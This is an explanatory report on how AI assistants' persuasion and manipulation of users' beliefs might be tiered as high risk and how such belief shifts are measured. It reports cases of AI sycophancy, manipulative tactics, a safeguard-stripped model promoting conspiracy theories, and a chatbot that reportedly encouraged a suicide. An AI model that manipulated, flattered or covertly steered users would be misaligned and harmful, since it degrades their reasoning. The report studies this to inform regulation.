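# When an AI Assistant's Influence on Beliefs Should Count as High Risk

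## Why every assistant changes beliefs, and what a risk tier is for

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions, explain things and give advice in conversation. People consult them about homework, symptoms, money and the news, and often come away believing something they did not believe before. Legislators and AI developers have begun to write rules for this kind of influence. Many of these rules sort AI systems or their uses by risk and attach heavier duties to the riskier ones, so someone has to decide which influence counts as high risk. A rule that covered all "influence on people's thoughts" would apply to nearly everything an assistant does.

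A student who has watched a fair coin land heads five times in a row puts the chance of tails on the next toss at 60%. An AI tutor explains that earlier tosses have no effect on the next one, and the student lowers the estimate to 50%. A voter rates a candidate at 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, talks with a chatbot run by the candidate's campaign, and then rates the candidate at 55. Both people have moved ten points. That is a realistic shift for a political conversation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports an average shift of about that size from an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with chatbots.

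Many people would want special rules for the campaign, but hardly anyone would want them for the tutor. The size of the shift can't be the reason. Truth seems more relevant, since a fair coin has a right answer, 50%, and a candidate's rating has none, but the campaign's chatbot may have said nothing false. Simon also describes an experiment during elections in the US, Canada and Poland, where chatbots that backed a leading candidate changed people's preferences by using relevant facts and evidence. The difference may not be that somebody else chose what the voter should end up believing either, since a teacher also decides in advance what a lesson will teach.

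The remaining differences are smaller. The student wanted the correction, can check it with a coin and gains from having it. The voter's new opinion benefits the campaign, whether or not it benefits the voter. If the campaign hid its part in the chatbot, the voter also had no reason to be on guard. That last case is covert steering, which means pushing a user, without telling them, towards a view or choice that someone else selected.

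### How much of the use is advice, teaching and information

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The latest detailed breakdown of ChatGPT use is a year older. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. "Practical guidance", meaning help that fits the particular user, made up about 29% of use, including tutoring and teaching (10.2% of all messages) and general how-to advice (8.5%). "Seeking information", a close substitute for web search, had grown from 14% to 24% in a year.

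The same researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted and labelled 49% "Asking", which means seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. Consumer accounts were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day at the time, so roughly 270 million a day were for tutoring. The tutoring share is probably too low, because the classified sample leaves out users who gave their age as under 18.

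OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports the same broad pattern in August 2026: practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses, and asking was still the largest category outside work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

About half of US adults (49%) have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Good Morning America's report on a survey of 5,119 adults described in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of all adults use them to search for information, 20% to get medical advice, 13% to get news and 10% to look for emotional support or advice.

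Requests for personal advice in a stricter sense are rarer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a random sample of a million conversations and found that in about 6%, users asked what they should do in their own lives. This excludes questions seeking only facts or general opinions. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

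"Advice" can mean 6% of use or 49%, depending on who defines it. The two figures come from different products and shouldn't be compared too closely, but a gap this large is a reason to be careful when drafting a rule around the word. These numbers also don't measure belief. Anthropic points out that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

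### The terms

In everyday speech, people treat several kinds of influence as one. The table separates them, using the example of someone deciding whether to have a heart operation.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Taking something to be true | "Most patients survive this operation." |
| Attitude | Being for or against something, more or less strongly | "I would rather avoid surgery." |
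| Persuasion | Influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist | An assistant argues for the operation, fairly or unfairly. |
| Rational persuasion | Changing a mind with relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject | The assistant gives survival and complication rates and links to the studies. |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by getting around or weakening a person's reasoning, not by informing it | The assistant keeps returning to the user's dread of becoming a burden. |
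| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief, for some purpose other than the truth | The assistant denies that complications ever occur. |
| Coercion | Influence through a threat or incentive that the person cannot realistically resist | An insurer's assistant threatens to cancel the user's cover. |
| Nudge | A subtle, non-coercive influence on how someone decides, with the aim of a better choice | The assistant quotes a 90% survival rate and leaves out the 10% death rate. |

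This report uses "belief" as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it in *Belief* (2006). Its definitions of persuasion, deception and coercion come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers. The paper uses "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Some writers, such as Simon, use "persuasion" only for giving people reasons and contrast it with manipulation. A policy that restricts "persuasive AI" could therefore include or exclude manipulation, depending on the definition.

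El-Sayed and colleagues define both rationally persuasive and manipulative outputs as likely to convince people to "shape, reinforce, or change their behaviours, beliefs, or preferences". The definitions differ in how the outputs do this. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A rule based only on whether beliefs change therefore can't distinguish the two.

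Sorting real conversations is harder than the table suggests. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. Philosophers still lack a broad theory of what manipulation means and when it is wrong, according to Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025). Rational persuasion depends on reasons that people can examine, but they may not bother to examine them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide, while only 4% of users regularly click through to the original sources.

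An assistant cannot avoid doing something very like nudging, because every answer leaves things out and puts something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that even a purely informational nudge might manipulate through its choice of information. Some defenders of nudging reply that a doctor has to state either the survival rate or the death rate first, so choosing deliberately isn't manipulative. The encyclopedia answers that passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The same reply applies to the argument that all assistants influence people anyway. Unavoidable influence is a reason not to regulate every answer, but it doesn't justify aiming that influence on purpose.

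### What a tier does, and what it can attach to

A risk tier is a category of AI use or model that carries a fixed set of duties, such as testing, disclosure or prohibition. With tiers, regulators and developers don't have to argue each case afresh, and a company can know before release what it will have to do. The drawback is that everything in the tier gets the same duties, including things that nobody had in mind. A lot therefore depends on what the tier applies to, and there are four main candidates.

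One basis for a risk tier is a model's capability. Google DeepMind has an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. This is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says the level helps the company track models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. A developer can test for this capability before release. But the tutor and the campaign's chatbot may well run on the same model, and a capability tier would then put them in the same category.

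A product's purpose immediately distinguishes those two. Risk classification in the EU depends largely on intended purpose, the use that a provider declares for a system. This suits a product with one use, but a general assistant may teach in one message and give shopping advice in the next, and the usage figures above suggest that no single purpose would describe it.

Rules can also depend on conduct within a conversation, whatever the product is for. One measure is propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Google DeepMind's researchers counted these tactics in transcripts, both with and without instructions to manipulate, and King reports that models used them most when explicitly told to. A risk tier based on conduct would cover a campaign chatbot that frightens voters but not one that argues honestly. It would require a person or classifier to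 examine the conversations, and a workable definition of manipulation.

That leaves the outcome for the user, which might be a changed belief, a changed action or an injury. The choice matters because the student and the voter score exactly the same if we count only how many points their beliefs moved. Efficacy, meaning how often or how far an attempt at influence changes beliefs or behaviour, also varies by subject. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, using tasks such as simulated investments and choices between dietary supplements. AI was least effective at harmful manipulation on health topics, and King reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another. If that holds outside the laboratory, a tier based on outcomes would need separate evidence for finance, health and politics.

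Conduct and outcome are easy to confuse. King contrasts a model that gives facts for a healthcare decision that improves someone's well-being with a model that uses fear to push someone into a harmful one. Both the method and the result differ, so a rule-maker can't use this contrast to decide which should count. Mixed cases are harder. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who accepts sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient, so rational persuasion leads to harm. The fitness coach may be the reverse, if the shaming works and the client gets healthier. A tier based on conduct would include the coach but not the meal advice, while a tier based on outcome would do the opposite.

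### Two ways a tier can go wrong

A high-risk tier can cover ordinary advice. If the test is "influences beliefs", the student's tutor needs the same testing and paperwork as the campaign's chatbot, and a cautious provider may stop answering, which also harms people. Anthropic found people asking Claude about immigration routes, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt, and some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without the AI's imperfect answers, those users may get no answer at all.

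The opposite error is to miss harmful influence that looks like advice. Anthropic looked for sycophancy, excessive agreement with the user, and found it in 9% of guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude would agree outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story. Those replies didn't come from a campaign or advertiser, and a tier for products whose declared purpose is persuasion would miss them. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a far graver case, in which a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to, to show that a chatbot can persuade even when no one designed it to.

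Narrowing a tier to exclude harmless exchanges tends to make it miss more harmful ones, and ordinary use is so heavy that even a fairly accurate screen would make many errors of both kinds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one "Asking" message in a thousand led to a harmful attempt at influence. At the 2025 volume of about 1.3 billion such messages a day, that would be 1.3 million a day. A tier covering all advice would include 999 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. A screen that caught 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would still flag about 13 million harmless ones a day, or eleven for every harmful one it caught. It would also miss 130,000 harmful ones a day.

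## How to measure a change in belief

Transcripts can't show whether a conversation changed anyone's mind, so researchers use randomised experiments. They assign some people to have the conversation and others to do something else, then compare the two groups' beliefs. The same conversation can appear to have a large or small effect, depending on what the comparison group does and the unit used to measure the change in belief.

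### The experiment, step by step

Suppose a city is debating a tram line, and researchers want to know how much a chatbot arguing for it changes opinions. (The tram and its numbers are invented.) They first ask each participant to rate the statement "The city should build the tram" from 0 to 100. People who start near the top of the scale have little room to move up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and chose their first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate.

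Next, the researchers randomly assign people to the chatbot or to a comparison group. If participants chose for themselves, people who were already starting to favor the tram might pick the chatbot, and the researchers would mistake a change that was already under way for the chatbot's effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the comparison group shows roughly what would have happened without the chatbot.

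Participants then have the conversation, which in the 2025 experiments lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. People who quit at this stage can undo the benefit of randomising. If the chatbot annoys the tram's opponents so much that they leave, the remaining group will look more favourable even if nobody has changed their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. The main results held when they repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

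Afterwards, both groups rate the statement again. If the chatbot group goes from 50 to 62 and the comparison group from 50 to 51, the belief shift is 11 points, not 12, because the comparison group moved one point without the chatbot. Some researchers ask a third time, weeks later, to see how much of the difference remains.

### What to compare the conversation with

The comparison group determines what the experiment measures. In this invented example, every group starts at 50 and the chatbot group ends at 62.

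| Comparison group | Its final average | Chatbot group's lead | What the lead measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50 | 12 | The whole effect of having the conversation |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 51 | 11 | The effect of discussing the tram, apart from that of chatting with an AI |
| Web search about the tram | 55 | 7 | What the chatbot adds to looking things up |
| One-sided leaflet for the tram | 58 | 4 | What the conversation adds to a written case for the tram |

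Researchers have used versions of all of these. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had their comparison group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) assigned people to a chatbot or a search engine. Each participant researched two of four political topics, and their answers on the other two showed how much they drifted without research.

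The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters. Talking to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved people's opinions 10.5 points more than having no persuasive conversation, but only 3.6 points more than reading a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. The message alone must therefore have moved opinions by about 6.9 points. If the message is what people would otherwise have read, 6.9 points is the baseline influence, the shift that an ordinary alternative would have caused. The remaining 3.6 points are the excess shift, which the assistant adds.

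An assistant's effect on beliefs looks smaller when it is compared with a strong alternative. In the nine Google DeepMind studies, the comparison group read one-sided information cards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cards were unusually effective on health, which could partly explain why AI seemed least effective there.

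For a rule about assistants, the excess shift is usually the more useful figure, since forbidding the assistant wouldn't stop people from searching or reading leaflets. But the comparison should match what users would do without the assistant. For people who can't reach a professional, the right comparison may be with no information at all.

### Four ways to state the size of a shift

**Scale points** are the simplest measure. The tram chatbot's 11-point lead over the unrelated chat is easy to understand, but an 11-point shift on a 100-point scale can't be compared directly with a one-point shift on a seven-point scale.

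**Standard deviations** make that comparison possible. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 25 points for the tram, a shift of 11 points is 11/25, or 0.44 standard deviations. The drawback is that the result depends on who takes part. Among people whose opinions vary half as much, the same 11-point shift would be 0.88 standard deviations.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Starting beliefs therefore clustered around the middle of the 100-point scale, and a fall of 12.1 points came to 1.06 standard deviations. The same fall would have been far fewer standard deviations in a sample that included firm believers and firm sceptics.

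An **odds ratio** suits outcomes with only two possibilities, such as whether an opponent of the tram becomes a supporter. Suppose 30 of 100 opponents switch after the chat and 20 of 100 switch after the leaflet. The odds of switching are 30/70, or 0.43, after the chat and 20/80, or 0.25, after the leaflet. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. Only 50% more people switched after the chat, so reading the ratio as "70% more people switched" would overstate the difference. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the outcome is. If 17 people in a thousand had switched after the chat and 10 in a thousand after the leaflet, the ratio would again be about 1.7.

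**Weight of advice** applies when the assistant recommends a number. It measures how far someone moves from their own estimate towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A resident guesses that the tram will cost £200 million. The assistant says £300 million, and the resident settles on £240 million. The resident has moved £40 million of the £100 million between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 0.4. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

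The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because it would divide by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it is also unstable when the two are close. A resident who starts at £298 million and ends at £304 million gets a weight of 3 for a trivial change.

People usually give advice less than half the weight when they revise an estimate. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites a pooled average weight of 0.39. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 17,296 people, participants moved 32% of the way towards advisers who seemed poor and 48% of the way towards advisers who seemed good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, notes that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, so a high weight isn't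 a warning sign in itself.

Weight of advice also doesn't distinguish the effect of the advice from revisions people would have made anyway on a second look. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* by randomising the advice. They showed each of 400 South Korean employees one of two AI-generated pension portfolios, one riskier than the other, and let them revise their own. Everyone had a second look, so a difference between the groups had to come from the content of the advice. The difference between the groups' final choices was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations.

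### When the message doesn't reach everyone

In real life, many people never open the chatbot. Suppose the tram campaign sends a link to a random half of the city's voters. Of the voters who get the link, 60% open it and talk to the chatbot, and nobody in the other half can use it. Support for the tram ends at 46% among voters who got the link and 40% among the rest.

The 6 percentage point difference is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to the treatment, including those it never reached. Comparing only the people who opened the link with everyone else would be misleading, because voters who choose to chat about a tram probably differ from voters who don't. Keeping everyone in their assigned group preserves the randomisation.

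To estimate the effect on the people reached, researchers divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the exposure gap, which is the difference in the share of each group that received the message. Here that is 6/0.60, or 10 points. This assumes that the 40% who ignored the link contributed nothing to the difference in outcomes, so the other 60% produced all of it.

That division assumes that being assigned to the treatment changes opinions only through the conversation. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction. If the campaign's email said "Trams cut traffic by a third", it could persuade people who never clicked, and researchers would wrongly attribute the email's effect to the chatbot. When some people in the comparison group can also get the message, researchers must also assume that being assigned to the treatment doesn't make anyone less likely to receive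 it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) relies on both assumptions and reports an estimate roughly double the effect of assignment alone, because assignment raised exposure by 51 percentage points.

Someone estimating the campaign's effect on the vote needs the 6 points. Someone deciding whether the conversation itself deserves a safeguard needs the 10.

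The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan went a step further when they studied how the arrival of Fox News affected voting. A message can't convert people who already agree with it, so their persuasion rate also adjusts for the number of people left to persuade. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the formula as:

persuasion rate (%) = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

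- yT is the share of the treatment group that ends up with the view or behaviour in question, here 0.46.
- yC is the same share in the comparison (control) group, here 0.40.
- eT is the share of the treatment group that received the message, here 0.60.
- eC is the share of the comparison group that received it, here 0.
- y0 is the share that would hold the view if there were no message at all, here 0.40.

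The campaign's persuasion rate is therefore 100 × 0.06/0.60 × 1/0.60, or about 16.7%. The chatbot persuaded about one in six of the people who heard it and didn't already agree.

A high persuasion rate can accompany a small overall effect. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%.

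Researchers often can't observe y0 and use yC instead. The two are equal in the tram example because nobody in the comparison group could use the chatbot. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other had used it, the exposure gap would still be 60 points, but the chatbot would have caused some of the 40% support in the comparison group. The true y0 would be 38%, and the rate would be about 16.1%.

A more serious problem is that the people who open the link may be unusually easy or hard to persuade. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that the usual formula doesn't, in general, give the persuasion rate of any actual population. For the tram, Jun and Lee's method gives only a range for the whole electorate. The rate is 10% if the chatbot would have persuaded none of the voters who ignored the link, and 77% if those voters were all opponents and it would have persuaded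 every one. Even this range assumes that the chatbot never turns a supporter against the tram.

### Whether people end up closer to the truth

None of these measures distinguishes learning from being misled. Where a question has a correct answer, researchers can measure how much closer to it a person gets:

gain in accuracy = |initial belief − correct answer| − |final belief − correct answer|

The vertical bars give the size of the gap, regardless of its direction. The student who lowered the chance of tails from 60% to 50% gains 10 points.

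Suppose that 25% of comparable tram lines went over budget, and that two residents both guess 50%. After each talks to a different assistant, the first resident lowers the guess to 25% and the second raises it to 75%. Both guesses have moved 25 points, but the first resident's error has fallen from 25 points to zero, while the second's has grown from 25 points to 50.

Costello and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant had named. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The two changes were similar in size, but an automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false, so the increase was mostly harmful and the decrease mostly beneficial.

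Luettgau and colleagues tested factual beliefs with both true and false statements. If an assistant only made people more inclined to agree with things, their agreement with true statements would rise and look like learning, but their agreement with false ones would rise too.

Someone still has to decide the correct answer, and "true" isn't always precise enough. If the evidence makes a claim 70% likely, a person whose confidence in it rises from 60% to 100% has become less accurate, but a test that treats the claim as true would record a 40-point gain.

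Whether the city should spend its money on a tram or on a hospital has no correct answer of this kind. Researchers can still score the factual beliefs behind the opinion, such as what the tram will cost. They can also check the accuracy of what the assistant told people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments and judged 81% of them accurate. But accurate claims can still make a misleading case. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, its claims for the conspiracy theories scored an average of 86 out of 100 for accuracy, yet it still raised belief in them by 4.6 points.

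Another test is to correct the assistant's errors and see whether the person keeps the new opinion. After the original version of the experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims made in support of the conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell by 19 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This suggests that the original change depended heavily on the false claims, but the second conversation was also persuasive, so some of the fall may be a new effect rather than a reversal of the first.

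Researchers can measure the consequences of practical decisions. There is no single correct pension portfolio, but Choi and colleagues could calculate each one's risk and expected return. People who saw the riskier recommendation chose portfolios with more risk and a higher expected return, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk. Neither recommendation was better by that measure, and whether the extra risk suited someone depended on their circumstances.

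### What can distort the result

Participants may try to please the experimenter. After a chatbot has praised trams for nine minutes, people can guess what the researchers are looking for, and some may raise their rating out of politeness. Giving the control group an unrelated chat doesn't remove this problem, because that group gets no such hint. Giving them a one-sided leaflet is better, since both groups can then guess. Asking participants for a bigger commitment than a rating also helps. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Politeness could have contributed, but it's a less convincing explanation for a real signature than for a few points on a scale.

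Researchers also pay participants to engage with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, who did this, caution that such engagement may be hard to achieve elsewhere. If the tram chatbot moves people by 11 points but only 5% of the city would ever have that conversation, the city's average opinion moves by about half a point. Even if the laboratory figure is a fair estimate of what one conversation does, it can be a poor guide to the effect of releasing the product.

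Effects also fade. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Fading is hard to measure because many participants don't return for the follow-up survey. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes an experiment in which a way of presenting a bill raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points ten days later. Only about half of the sample answered the second time, so the later figure was statistically indistinguishable from both zero and 0.71.

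Finally, what people say they believe may not match what they do. Costello and colleagues found that arguing for conspiracy theories changed participants' beliefs about as much as arguing against them. But arguing against them considerably improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for them had little effect on the posts.

In the petition experiments, there was little correlation between how much conversations changed attitudes and how much they increased signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed with so few conditions, and all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points. But attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported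 the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An experiment that measured only beliefs would have missed much of the effect on those supporters.

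## How much search, teaching and advice already change beliefs

An assistant's excess shift depends on what its users would otherwise have read or heard. Search engines are the most important alternative, because people ask both many of the same questions. Teachers, textbooks and human advisers are also alternatives. All of these change people's beliefs, sometimes by a lot, and they sometimes make those beliefs less accurate.

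### Chatbots against web search

The most direct comparison comes from Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They ran trials with 2,858 UK residents. In one, 1,147 people researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with a search engine, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model. They rated eight true and eight false statements on the four topics before and after the research.

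On topics they had researched, people agreed more with true statements and less with false ones. Research raised the odds of giving a true statement a higher rating, relative to a false one, by about 30% (0.26 in log-odds, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.32).

The estimated improvement was nearly the same for chatbots and search engines, with a difference of 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13). The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. To show equivalence, the interval would have to fit inside that range, but it extends past both ends. The researchers instead count the fact that it covers the whole range in favour of "no difference". The true difference could be as large as half the average benefit of doing the research. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

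In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to persuade users or to support their existing beliefs. Neither instruction detectably changed how well people told true from false, compared with ordinary GPT-4o (0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so the design can't show that telling a chatbot to persuade has no effect. If it pushed some people towards the truth and others away from it, the two effects could cancel out in average accuracy, however far each person moved. The result does suggest that persuasion in random directions leaves people about as well informed on average, but a campaign wouldn't choose its direction at random.

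Research also changed political opinions. People came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones on the topics they had researched, by 0.23 in log-odds, and chatbots and search engines again differed by only about 0.02. Comparing chatbots only with no research would therefore suggest that they push users to the left, but would miss that search engines do so by about the same amount.

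Other comparisons found partly similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help in two nationally representative experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than Google users, although they understood the material better. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports a less reassuring experiment with 922 people in the US and India, in which GPT-4o users said they learned more but were worse at recognising misinformation. That experiment tested news retrieval, which may be harder for a chatbot than long-running policy questions. Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* also describes a study in which googling led to deeper knowledge than reading chatbot summaries.

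The UK AI Security Institute's account of the British trials, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, calls widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "somewhat exaggerated", but adds that models change with each release. Search is changing too. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now include AI-generated summaries, so what their search group did is closer to older ways of looking things up.

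### A chatbot against the official voter guide

A search engine and a chatbot may give people different facts. *BallotBot*, a study by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, avoided this problem by using the same source for both groups. The researchers recruited 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election and assigned each to a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half received a web page version of the official guide that the state mails to voters. The other half received BallotBot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the guide.

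Participants took a quiz with either the guide or BallotBot open. The groups did equally well on basic questions, which the first page or two of the guide answered. On questions that required reading further, guide users got 75.7% right and BallotBot users got 89.4% right. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer to these harder questions.

But participants took the quiz with their source open, so a correct answer doesn't show that they came to believe it. About 35% of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in. BallotBot helped people find answers, but there is no sign that they remembered more of them. A week later, when nobody could consult either source, the groups' scores were only 0.3 points apart.

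Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on voting either. BallotBot users were 1, 9 and 9 percentage points more likely to report voting "yes" on the three measures. Each comparison included only 218 to 262 voters, so none of these differences is distinguishable from zero, and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of several points. If better access to a neutral guide did change some votes, most people would welcome that shift in beliefs.

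### What the order of search results does

The best-known experiments on search concern the order of results. In Epstein and Robertson's *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), participants read about political candidates, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine and chose again. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw those favouring one candidate listed first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more", and by much more in some groups.

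This figure is the percentage increase in the number of people supporting the candidate whom the ranking favoured. It doesn't mean that 20 voters in every 100 switched. In a later experiment by the same research group, reported in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024), the increase was 25% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. Before the search, 124 of the 246 people who saw biased results held the favoured view, and afterwards 155 did. The net gain of 31 people is 25% of 124, but only 12.6% of all 246.

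Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, re-examined Epstein and Robertson's 2015 figures. In the most realistic study, Indian voters searched for information about three candidates just before a real election. The favoured candidate gained between 2% and 4% of all voters in the group, depending on the candidate. Epstein and Robertson's own measure gives 10.6% for the same data. They reached about 20% by leaving out people who had supported the favoured candidate and then moved away, arguing that a search engine could learn not to show these people the biased ranking. The 80% figure Epstein has quoted in the press comes from one of many small subgroups, a few of which will show large shifts by chance.

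Zweig also noticed that the researchers made little use of their control groups. In a large online study, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew. Rankings that favoured one candidate moved 25% of the group towards her, and rankings that favoured her opponent moved 13% towards him. But 6% of the people who saw a balanced ranking also moved towards her. Measured against that group, each biased ranking shifted choices by about 19 percentage points. The Indian study had no such group, so even its 2% to 4% may include changes unrelated to the order of the results.

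Replications have found the same effect, mostly among people with weak opinions. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested 3,600 participants in 39 countries, using the 2015 British election. Biased search rankings raised support for the candidate they favoured by 39.0%. A banner warning of the bias reduced the increase to 22.1%, and labels on individual results reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates eliminated it. Without a warning, people who noticed the bias shifted more than people who didn't, so awareness of bias may not be much protection.

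Epstein and Li found increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% on AI, fracking and the origins of homosexuality, but they included only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic. Elsewhere the effect has been hard to find. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), the degree of bias in the results didn't affect how people's attitudes changed. Ranking seems to matter most when people know and care little about the question. An assistant may therefore have more influence when it answers an obscure question than when it argues about a famous politician.

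### What people type, and what they find

A search engine can push people in different directions even if nobody has rigged it. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked people to write search terms on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed. When participants researched a food they had chosen themselves, their terms still leaned this way, though only 8% said they had been trying to confirm their view.

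The researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In a further test, participants saw the same results whichever phrase they were given, and the difference disappeared, so the results had caused it, not the phrases. When the researchers showed people ChatGPT's answers to the same kind of one-sided query, beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

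Search can also make people believe false things. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, with or without encouragement to look them up. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In the first experiment, searching raised the share of people who rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to 36%. The increases in the other four ranged from 6.6 to 10.7 points.

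In the second experiment, people judged whether an article was true before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

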